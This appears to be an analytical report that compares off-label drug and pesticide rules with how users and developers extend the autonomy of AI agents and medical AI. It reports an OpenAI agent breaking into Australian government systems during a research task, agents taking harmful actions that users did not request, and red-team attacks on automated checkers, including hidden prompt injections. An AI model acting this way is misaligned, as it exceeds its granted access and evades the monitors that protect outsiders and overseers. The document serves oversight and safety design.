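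A binding label protects neighbours only if people obey it and its directions are sound. Monsanto began selling crops that could survive the weedkiller dicamba before the EPA had approved a version of it for spraying over them. Some farmers illegally sprayed older versions, which drifted and damaged other people's fields. The EPA approved new versions in late 2016, but in 2017 a University of Missouri scientist estimated that dicamba had injured 3.6 million acres of soybeans. Manufacturers largely blamed careless spraying. Many university scientists thought the new versions could also evaporate and spread, even when farmers followed the label.

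### Does third-party harm explain the differences?

The table sets these regimes beside ordinary prescribing and human antibiotics.

| Product and use | Who mainly bears the harm | Who decides on an unlabelled use | How exceptions are made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most human drugs | The patient, who has agreed | The doctor | None needed |
| Human antibiotics | The patient, and other people who later catch resistant infections | The doctor | None needed, though hospitals can set limits |
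| Growth hormone | The person who takes it | Congress, which forbids it | The FDA approves a new use |
| Thalidomide | A fetus | The doctor, under FDA conditions | None for the conditions, which cover every use |
| Shock devices for self-injury, if the FDA finalises its ban | Patients who often can't refuse | The FDA | Approved research |
| Drugs for pets | The animal | The vet | Rarely needed |
| Drugs for food animals | The animal, and people exposed to residues or resistant bacteria | The vet, except where the FDA bars the use | The FDA changes its list |
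| Pesticides | Neighbours, farm workers, consumers and wildlife | The EPA, apart from small variations | State registration or an emergency exemption |

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from vets, because the same profession treats pets and livestock under the same statute. A vet can legally give a dog some drugs that would be illegal to give a cow, and the main difference is that people eat beef and drink milk. Thalidomide and pesticides also fit the pattern. Growth hormone doesn't, since Congress took away doctors' discretion even though the user bears most of the harm.

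Antibiotics for people are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2019 that resistant infections killed more than 35,000 Americans a year. Unnecessary prescriptions contribute to resistance, and a study published in 2016 found that at least 30% of antibiotic prescriptions outside hospitals were unnecessary. Yet doctors may prescribe fluoroquinolone antibiotics off-label, even though vets may not give them off-label to cows.

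The law treats doctors differently from vets partly because a patient with a serious infection could die while waiting for permission, and voters would find that harder to accept than the loss of a calf. The harm from a single prescription is also tiny. American pharmacies dispense roughly 250 million antibiotic prescriptions a year. Even if those prescriptions caused all 35,000 deaths, that would be one death for about every 7,000 prescriptions, and no doctor could tell which one had caused it. The FDA also has limited power over medical practice. It can keep a list of forbidden uses for vets because Congress told it to, but Congress has not told it to keep one for doctors.

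Doctors don't have complete discretion over antibiotics. Since 2020 hospitals that take Medicare patients have had to run programmes to reduce unnecessary use, and some require a specialist's approval for certain drugs. These controls operate through institutions and don't cover most prescriptions written outside hospitals.

Third-party harm is therefore a good reason to limit discretion, but it doesn't reliably predict whether lawmakers will do so. They seem more willing to act when they can control the source of the harm and when a refusal won't leave an identifiable patient without treatment. A handful of American legal regimes, all shaped by history and lobbying, isn't enough to prove this.

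### Which AI agents can harm outsiders

None of these regimes concerns AI, so their application to agents is an inference. The usual argument for limiting someone's discretion over risks to others is that they will leave out costs that they don't bear. Let *b* be the benefit of a looser setting, *p* the chance of a serious failure, *D* the deployer's loss if it happens and *T* the loss to third parties. A deployer who considers only its own interests will loosen the setting when

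b > pD

but the change is worthwhile for everyone together only when

b > p(D + T)

Suppose a looser setting saves a company $20 a day but carries a 1 in 10,000 daily chance of a serious failure (these figures are invented). If a failure would cost the company $50,000, its expected loss is $5 a day, so it gains $15 a day on average. If the failure would also cost outsiders $1 million, their expected loss is $100 a day, and the company and outsiders together lose $85 a day on average. Lawsuits could make the company take the outsiders' loss into account, but American courts often don't let outsiders recover purely financial losses.

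When *T* is close to zero, as it is for many extensions of autonomy, there is a strong case for letting the deployer decide. For example, if a programmer lets an agent reorganise personal files on a laptop and it makes a mess, the programmer has to clean it up. Requiring anyone else's permission would be like requiring a vet to ask the FDA before giving a dog amitriptyline.

Other extensions affect people who never agreed to them. An agent with a company's email account can send false information to customers, and one that can publish code can break software that thousands of other firms use. The person selecting "Allow all" in VS Code sees the same menu in each case, so the name of the setting is a poor guide to the danger. The danger depends more on which accounts the agent can use, whether it can connect to the internet, and whether it can change systems that other people rely on.

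The cephalosporin and pesticide rules suggest letting deployers choose an agent's task freely while regulating its access to other people's systems more strictly. Some developers already do a little of this by setting an automated checker never to approve certain actions. The EU's AI Act mostly takes the opposite approach, sorting systems by purpose.

Deployers have a good argument against treating all outside contact like pesticide spraying, because nearly all useful work affects outsiders somehow. A rule against every possible harm to customers, for example, would stop an agent from answering their questions. The argument is weaker as a case for the freedom that doctors have with antibiotics. Lawmakers tolerate the risk of antibiotic resistance partly because a sick patient may urgently need the drug, while a deployer who has to wait for approval usually loses only time. Exceptions include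 an agent defending a hospital's network during an attack.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a private account or password. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files.

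Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. Bot Mutiny's later *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) states that the agent reached four systems in all. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached the records of individual patients or clients (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

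OpenAI itself was running the agent, a research model, and no deployer had loosened a setting. The breach therefore doesn't show that deployers misuse their freedom, and a rule that bound only deployers would not have prevented it. In medical terms, the accident happened in the manufacturer's laboratory. The breach is still good evidence of how far an agent can reach. A regulator that sorted agents by purpose would have had little reason to worry about this one, because a health research task sounds harmless. Yet the agent got into a government's systems, where OpenAI was not supposed to be testing anything.

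Third parties also had trouble finding out. OpenAI discovered the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation work. The review followed a July break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. OpenAI later said that it had wanted to finish investigating first and should have shared its early findings sooner. Agency staff read the email the next day but did not alert the national cybersecurity agency until 15 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra.

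OpenAI took about two months to detect the breach, even though it had the records and expertise to do so. A small company running an agent on its own servers might never notice a similar breach. A patient who feels ill after taking a new drug can at least tell the doctor who prescribed it, but an outsider whose server behaves oddly may not know that an agent was involved or whose it was.

### How quickly a setting can spread

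Third-party harm also grows when many people make the same mistake at once. Carpenter warns that the most advanced AI models could create "highly diffusive and contagious risk", and concludes that countries would need to coordinate their rules more closely than they do for medicines. Otherwise developers might move to wherever compliance cost least, and the harm could still cross borders. Some medical products, such as vaccines made from living organisms, can also carry risks that spread from person to person, but Carpenter observes that infectious disease specialists know at least some of the warning signs.

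Carpenter is writing about the risks of the models themselves. How quickly people can copy a setting makes the problem worse, though that is an inference from how software works. A doctor who tries a new off-label use writes one prescription for one patient. Other doctors have to hear about the use and decide for themselves, so even fen-phen took several years to catch on. A company, by contrast, can apply one permission setting to every programmer's computer in an afternoon, and a developer can change the default for far more people, as Anthropic did in August 2026.

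Copying can make the worst case much worse, even when it doesn't increase the average harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 deployers each design their own settings, and each has an independent 1% chance of making a dangerous mistake. On average, 100 will make one, and the number will almost always be between 70 and 130. If all 10,000 instead copy one setting with the same 1% chance of being dangerous, there is a 99% chance that none of them go wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is still 100, but insurers and emergency services can prepare for 100 failures much more easily than for 10,000 on the same day.

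Central control also makes some mistakes easier to correct. When the manufacturers withdrew fenfluramine, people still had tablets at home, whereas a developer that runs its own agents can tighten a default for all its customers within hours. It can't do that for a model that people have downloaded and run themselves, and an update can't recover private records that an agent has already sent to strangers.

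## When the product used off-label is itself an AI system

Hospitals use AI systems that the FDA regulates as medical devices, and the off-label precedent applies to these literally, whereas it is only an analogy for what a programmer does with a coding agent. Section 396, which protects doctors' freedom to use devices off-label, makes no exception for software. A radiologist may use an AI tool for a patient group or disease that its clearance doesn't mention.

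### How an AI device gets its label

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, explains that makers of high-risk devices typically have to run clinical trials. Makers of moderate-risk devices can instead show that their device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, a route called 510(k) clearance. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, counts 1,247 AI devices, of which 1,195 (96%) took the 510(k) route.

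Kim objects that equivalence to an older device means little for AI. The older device may contain no AI, and two models with the same design can perform differently even if they were trained on the same data. Kim overstates the problem in describing the route as free of testing requirements, since FDA reviewers can ask for data and the agency's rule for stroke-alert software requires performance tests. Still, the evidence is often limited. A 2024 study that Kim cites found that only 3% of authorised AI devices had a disclosed clinical trial. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label can at least draw on trials of its doses and side effects.

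### When an alert becomes a diagnosis

Kim's main example is Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke. The software examines brain scans for a blocked large artery or bleeding, both signs of stroke, and alerts a doctor to read the suspicious scans first. It is cleared to prioritize scans, not to diagnose stroke. But if doctors notice that the alerts are usually right, they may start to treat an alert as a diagnosis and the absence of one as ruling out a stroke. Kim fears this could become the standard of care before anyone has studied it.

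Suppose, with invented figures, that such a tool catches 90% of strokes and wrongly flags 10% of patients without one. Among 1,000 emergency patients, 200 with strokes, it flags 180 of the strokes and 80 other patients, and misses 20 strokes. In the cleared use, a doctor still reads those 20 scans, but later than if the tool had flagged them. If doctors take the lack of a flag to mean there was no stroke, they may send some of those patients home.

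Using the tool on different patients can also make its alerts less reliable, even though the software hasn't changed. Among 1,000 people with ordinary headaches, ten of whom were having strokes, it would flag nine of the strokes and 99 other people. Only one alert in 12 would be right, compared with about seven in ten in the emergency department.

In practice its accuracy would probably change too. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for reading scans, 70 of which did worse on data from outside the sources used to develop them. About half lost 5% or less of their accuracy, but a few lost more than 20%. A tool that loses accuracy when it is used at another hospital could easily lose more when doctors use it on a group of patients it has never been tried on.

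### What the doctor can judge

A radiologist who doubts an imaging tool can look for the bleeding on the scan, an advantage that a drug doesn't offer. That advantage is lost if the software predicts something nobody can see yet, such as whether a patient will get worse next week, or if the hospital uses it because no radiologist is available.

Davis argues that doctors may be unable to make an informed decision about off-label AI. Medical licensing doesn't require knowledge of AI, and doctors can't see how a complex model reached its answer. They may not even know that a product contains AI. In a study Davis cites, the makers of 15 of the 119 sampled devices advertised AI or machine learning online, although the FDA clearance didn't mention it.

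Kim argues that AI needs testing in each new use because, like drugs, it can be opaque, whereas the device rules suit products that a reviewer can understand by inspection. A doctor who wants to put a catheter in an unusual place can compare its width and flow rate with the vein. But nobody could have predicted from the chemistry of Adderall, a drug for attention deficit disorder, what dose would safely help a child lose weight, yet one American doctor prescribed it to about 800 children for that purpose.

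That argument is persuasive, but Kim also suggests that off-label use has caused relatively little harm because drugs and devices each get the right kind of evaluation. This is hard to accept given the history of fen-phen and benfluorex, and most off-label drug uses in the 2001 American survey had little or no scientific support. AI tools would need better testing than off-label drugs usually get.

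Errors are also harder to notice. A patient whose stroke the software missed has no reason to suspect the software. Doctors don't reliably catch its mistakes either. In a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which Kim cites, clinicians diagnosed patients from written cases. Their accuracy rose by about three percentage points when they saw a sound model's predictions, and fell by about 11 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased one.

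Software updates add a difficulty that has no real equivalent with tablets. A doctor who has seen amitriptyline help 50 patients with nerve pain can expect the next packet to contain the same drug, but an AI tool may have changed since last month. The FDA lets manufacturers make updates described in their original application, but Kim points out that retraining even the last layer of a model can shift its accuracy by tens of percentage points. The manufacturer has much less reason to check that an update still works for an off-label use than for the labelled one, so the off-label use could get worse without anyone knowing.

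Hospitals can reduce these risks by running the software on old scans from patients whose diagnoses they already know and counting its mistakes before it affects anyone's treatment. They can't test a drug on past patients this way. A hospital that tests its own off-label use of the software, and repeats the test after each update, may have better evidence than many doctors have for off-label drugs.

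### Who should do the checking

Davis wants the FDA to make manufacturers consider foreseeable off-label uses before approval and describe the dangers in the user manual. Davis also wants state medical boards to require doctors who use AI to be trained in it. In support, Davis cites *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), in which Washington's supreme court held that the maker of a surgical robot had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. Hospitals are a sensible audience for warnings about AI, since they usually buy and install it. But the case also shows that a warning may achieve little. The manual advised against using the robot for prostate surgery on obese patients, and the surgeon operated on one anyway.

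MIT News' *Should we label AI systems like prescription drugs?* describes a proposal for labels on health AI that list approved uses, "ingredients" and potential side effects. If the ingredients included the training data, doctors could see whether it covered patients like their own.

Kim would go further and let the FDA refuse clearance because of uses the manufacturer hasn't proposed. That would be a drastic change, because almost any model that can sort scans by urgency can also be used to diagnose. The FDA could end up keeping a useful alert off the market because doctors might rely on it too much. Kim's other proposal for the present system is that a new AI device should have to match the older one on recent data from outside its training set. This would have fewer drawbacks and catch many weak products. Kim thinks the FDA's drug centre could regulate medical AI in the short term, but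 that in the long term medical AI needs its own centre within the agency.

In their study of the ethics of off-label imaging AI, Whitney and colleagues warn that banning it could deprive patients of benefits. They favour an approach in which developers, hospitals, clinicians and patients share responsibility for preventing harm. Health workers may disagree on how much freedom to allow. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, respondents were split on whether professionals should use AI only for its designed purpose. One gave the example of doctors prescribing diabetes drugs for weight loss, and one suggested requiring ethical approval for such uses of AI.

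Other legal scholars think the problem is less new than it is made out to be. Many existing devices can do more than their makers intend, and regulators and doctors already cope with that. A language model can answer almost any medical question, so a manufacturer that had to assess every foreseeable use in advance might never finish. These scholars think device regulators shouldn't carry the whole burden, and that in many cases hospitals should monitor how staff use these tools. That suits a large hospital with its own data specialists better than a small clinic, and it doesn't help people who use a health app at home.

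### The AI Airlock workshop

The British medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a programme called the AI Airlock, in which companies work through regulatory problems using real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports on a discussion in February 2026 among people from industry, the health service, universities and patient groups. It records their views and isn't MHRA policy.

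One product, TORTUS, listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. Its maker has registered it in the lowest-risk class of medical device, but deciding when a note-taker starts to influence diagnosis is difficult. The other, Nu, is a health coach from the company Numan. Nu currently counts as a wellness tool, not a medical device, but Numan planned to have it explain customers' own blood test results. Participants thought Nu would approach the legal boundary once it interpreted personal medical data to diagnose, treat or manage a condition.

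Participants didn't trust disclaimers to prevent off-label use, and suggested that manufacturers build in restrictions, such as disabling diagnostic answers in a tool that isn't meant for clinicians. But they recognized that if a regulated health app refuses to answer, its users can ask a general chatbot that has no such restrictions. They recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. That seems unrealistic given how many people already ask ChatGPT health questions, and it would take useful information away from people who can't easily see a doctor.

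They doubted that ordinary users could tell when a product had moved outside its tested purpose, and suggested that doctors and the health service act as "smoke detectors". That can work for TORTUS, which doctors use every day, but less well for a health coach whose users may not have seen a doctor for years.

The workshop report also lists increased autonomy among the changes that may give a device a new intended purpose, which could mean a new risk class and a fresh assessment. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, focus on what a system is for and give little weight to whether a person checks its decisions. The British approach is closer to treating a permission setting as part of the label.

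But autonomy can also grow without anyone changing a setting. Participants described a "reliance bias paradox," in which doctors may stop checking TORTUS's notes as it proves accurate. The software would then be working unsupervised, even though the product and its instructions had stayed the same.

### Chatbots as therapists

Using a general chatbot as a therapist is closer to taking an unapproved drug without seeing a doctor than to off-label use in the strict sense. No regulator has approved the chatbot for any medical use, so there is no label to depart from, and no clinician has to be involved.

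An FDA advisory committee discussed AI therapy on 6 November 2025. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the agency had by then authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition. The chair said the meeting would not focus on widely available chatbots, but two academics, Agnew and Ong, raised them in the public session. They said many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and presented evidence that language models can reinforce delusions and help users harm themselves.

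Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth gave the committee more encouraging evidence about Therabot, a therapy chatbot his team built using material written by experts. In a randomised trial, it improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. But staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot would be safe on its own.

FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a hypothetical product that the agency asked the committee about, a prescription chatbot for adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. In the scenario, the manufacturer then wanted to widen the label step by step.

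| Proposed use | What a clinician still does | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with diagnosed depression | Diagnoses, prescribes and plans for a crisis | Trials with a better comparison than a waiting list, and monitoring after release |
| Without a prescription, for people already diagnosed | Has made the diagnosis | Mild cases only, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
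| Without a prescription, diagnosing and treating depression itself | Nothing | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a way to stop or get help |
| The same, for several conditions | Nothing | A very high standard of evidence and long-term research |

The committee considered all three extensions much riskier than the prescription version, with the last being the riskiest. It wanted even stronger evidence for patients aged 21 or under, and was very uncomfortable with these patients using such a product without a clinician. Members also wanted a common scale for a device's impact and autonomy, similar to the one for self-driving cars.

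This exercise comes closer to putting autonomy on a label than anything in drug regulation does. To remove the clinician, the manufacturer would have to ask the FDA and bring new evidence. A doctor might still use the prescription version off-label, for example for a patient with anxiety, but would know the patient and could follow up.

Nobody at the meeting settled who would be responsible for mistakes. One committee member asked whether it should be the developer, the clinician or the patient. Michael Abrams, of the consumer group Public Citizen, warned that companies might use FDA authorisation to protect themselves from claims by people they had harmed.

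The FDA has since asked more questions than it has answered. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on 18 August about how to assess generative AI devices before and after they reach patients. Reuter (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations*, reported that the agency was weighing the technology's "unique risks" against its promise for patient care. By November it had received hundreds of comments from patients, healthcare providers and companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

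Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. Their doubt comes from the old division between products and practice, because a chatbot that diagnoses and treats patients resembles both a product and a practitioner.

The FDA may also be loosening its requirements for market entry. Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a federal approach under which medical AI can reach patients first and be proven safe later. That would reverse the order that off-label drug prescribing depends on, where the regulator's review comes first. Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), a status check for an app company, found 1,614 authorised AI devices on the FDA's list in late September, but still no generative AI for a mental health condition.

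### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is instead loosening supervision of an AI system on a schedule fixed in advance. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October. An AI from Nolla Health can write new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made, and from then on checks only a weekly sample.

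The schedule widens the AI's autonomy but doesn't change its list of treatments. A doctor may decide that a patient needs a drug off-label, but Nolla's AI can't go outside its list, so a patient who needs tablets has to see someone else. This delays some patients, but it also limits the harm an unsupervised mistake can do.

These patient numbers are reasonable for acne creams but would be too small for more dangerous drugs. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or 0.6% after 500 patients without one. Patient numbers also measure experience rather than performance, since an AI that made ten serious mistakes would still reach its 100th patient. A sound schedule would loosen supervision only if the error rate stayed below a preset limit.

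Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. The list for Nolla's AI is much shorter, but Nolla's AI makes the first choice of drug itself, whereas a renewal continues a drug that a clinician has already chosen and the patient has already taken.

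## How users and companies already extend the autonomy of AI agents

Users of coding agents decide for themselves when to loosen supervision, whereas Utah decided in advance how supervision of Nolla's AI would loosen. The companies that make the agents can observe what users do. The best-measured case is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Most of the data come from Anthropic, which sells the product, but independent researchers have also begun to survey and test users.

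### How far users go past the default

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the company's models through its public API. By default, users still had to approve each action manually. The study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 or more. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work the agent does in response to one instruction), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

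These two findings are consistent, because a user who has switched approvals off can no longer stop a mistake by refusing a step and has to interrupt the agent instead. Experienced users may have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, though the figures don't show whether they interrupted in time.

The study doesn't prove that experience makes people more trusting. The automatic-approval data cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start. Anthropic also notes that some of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to their taste as they get to know it.

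By the summer, many users had given the agent much more autonomy than the default. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. In June, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. The 25% of sessions with checks off is close to the share of common drug uses in the United States that were off-label in 2001, although sessions and prescriptions are very different units.

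Other developers publish less about their users' settings. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it full access to avoid frequent requests for approval, and that a "sizable minority" of OpenAI's own staff had written rules that were too broad. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey of permission designs, shows that GitHub Copilot and Cursor also let users approve a whole session at once or skip approvals entirely, but it doesn't give figures for how many do. Anthropic's customers are therefore probably not unusual in giving agents more autonomy.

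Even when no setting changes, users can also supervise each agent less closely by running several at once and dividing their attention among them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and academics working as paid contractors, found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. Among OpenAI's own workers, 28.6% ran five or more at once during one week in June.

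Agents given this autonomy have sometimes caused problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of them, and approval prompts that didn't make the consequences clear were a factor in 31. Like case reports in medicine, these reports show that a problem exists but not how common it is.

### Who grants the most autonomy

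Off-label prescribing relies on an expert who fits the treatment to the patient. Evidence is mixed on whether users of coding agents make a similar judgement.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 programmers to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work, such as testing and planning. Differences between people explained 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%. This suggests that many programmers have a preferred level of autonomy that they use for most of their work. Some of the remaining 70% of the variation could come from programmers adjusting autonomy to particular tasks, so the survey doesn't show that they ignore risk.

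The survey included 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Worryingly, they approved agents' actions without close review more often than the others did for six of the seven types of action it covered. Programmers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve actions this way, even after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

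Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is more encouraging. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction when the user seemed expert in the task, compared with five for a novice, and the experts' sessions succeeded more often. So the people who delegate more work at a time tend to be those who understand it best. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, which wouldn't reveal a fault that appeared a month later.

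### Whether users read what they approve

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex, and points out that the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans. But a high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, and OpenAI cites this as evidence that the reviewer is practical to use.

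Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of these commands ran. The testers refused 143 times (13.6%), while Anthropic's automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

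The testers also became less careful during a session, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers caught only six commands that the checker missed, so the two together would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%.

The test has two important limits. The participants worked in an artificial environment, with no project or customers of their own to protect, so they had less reason to read carefully than a programmer with access to a company's database. Anthropic also chose the dangerous commands, and a checker may do better on obvious dangers than on actions that are harmful only in a particular setting.

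People did much better in an independent experiment. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who approved actions one at a time blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They saw few prompts, and each prompt explained in plain language what the assistant was about to do. Those conditions may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%, although the actions were also milder and the participants were different.

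Yan also tested two alternatives. In one, an automated reviewer approved some actions itself and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them. In the other, participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, fewer than either of the other groups. Most had chosen "ask" for nearly every category, then said yes when the assistant asked. A well-designed rule can therefore fail if it only delays the decision until the user is inclined to agree.

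Programmers' accounts also suggest fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the programmers who carefully reviewed most of the code an agent wrote still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Both surveys rely on volunteers describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

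Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since the user may only be tired. The same caution applies to developers who use approval rates to set a new default. The 97% figure is good evidence that the old prompts worked badly, but it doesn't show how much autonomy users would choose if they had time to think.

### How well automated checks work

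In Anthropic's "auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's riskier actions before they run. The agent can read files and edit code inside the project without this review. The second model receives the user's instructions and the proposed action, but not the agent's reasons, because Anthropic worried that a persuasive explanation could mislead the second model.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test of the checker on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent went further than its user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, but it is a clear improvement for someone who has turned the checks off.

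Anthropic then looked for harm in real use by having a model grade the severity of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts that had agreed to share data. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode.

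This comparison is the most relevant because it concerns real work, but it is also the easiest to misread. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have had different habits and projects. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged twice as many harmless sessions in auto mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would fall by about half even if auto mode were no safer.

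Anthropic also paid outside firms to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses that Anthropic then worked to fix, and the checker's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic never saw some of these attacks, which makes it less likely that the company had only patched the known examples.

Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hostile instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take over the agent. None of its attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But even with the checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so that result is mostly due to the models themselves.

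OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Most of the agent's actions stay inside a sandbox, an isolated area with limited access to files and networks, and a separate agent reviews requests to go outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

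The table compares the tests of people and checkers. The tests used different kinds of dangerous or unwanted actions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable across rows.

| Test | What the reviewer had to stop | Stopped by people | Stopped by an automated checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers | One clearly dangerous command each | 13.6% | 89% |
| Anthropic, internal sessions | 52 real actions that went too far | Not tested | 83% |
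| Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI | Artificial examples of actions that went too far | Not tested | 90.3% |
| Yan, people outside software | Seven unrequested everyday actions each | 59.6% | Referred all to people, who stopped 53.9% |

Automated checking seems better than a tired person clicking through prompts, but there is much weaker evidence that it is better than an attentive person with clear information. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers sometimes misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it isn't designed to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

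### How checked autonomy became the default

Users went beyond Claude Code's default level of autonomy before Anthropic changed it. Anthropic measured what they were doing, then built a checker and offered it as an optional alternative to turning approvals off. On 7 August 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default on several subscription plans, starting a week later. Large business customers initially had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change. In October Anthropic said it would extend the new default to most of its Claude apps.

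Anthropic designed auto mode's checker never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside destination, and organisations can add others. If the checker repeatedly blocks actions, the agent goes back to asking the user for permission. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest standing permissions while it runs, so for some people it is stricter than their previous setup.

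Anthropic automatically switched users who had never chosen a default to the new setting, while those who had already chosen a less cautious default could keep it. Some of the switched users had been reading every prompt, and the new setting may be less safe for them. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems, but users can follow that advice only if they know about it.

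### Compared with a change to a drug's label

This sequence resembles how doctors' discoveries sometimes reach a drug's label, but it was much faster. Propranolol got a new label six years after the first published report on its use for infant growths, while Anthropic changed its default six months after its study of how users extended autonomy.

A developer can move quickly partly because it can see much of what users do through its logs. Anthropic could count how many sessions began with the checks off and compare harmful actions under different settings. This visibility can also help a company decide when to restrict access. In July 2026, OpenAI said that internal use of a model built for long tasks had exposed failures that earlier tests missed. It paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and partly restored access after adding safeguards, including a monitor that can pause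 a session and alert the user.

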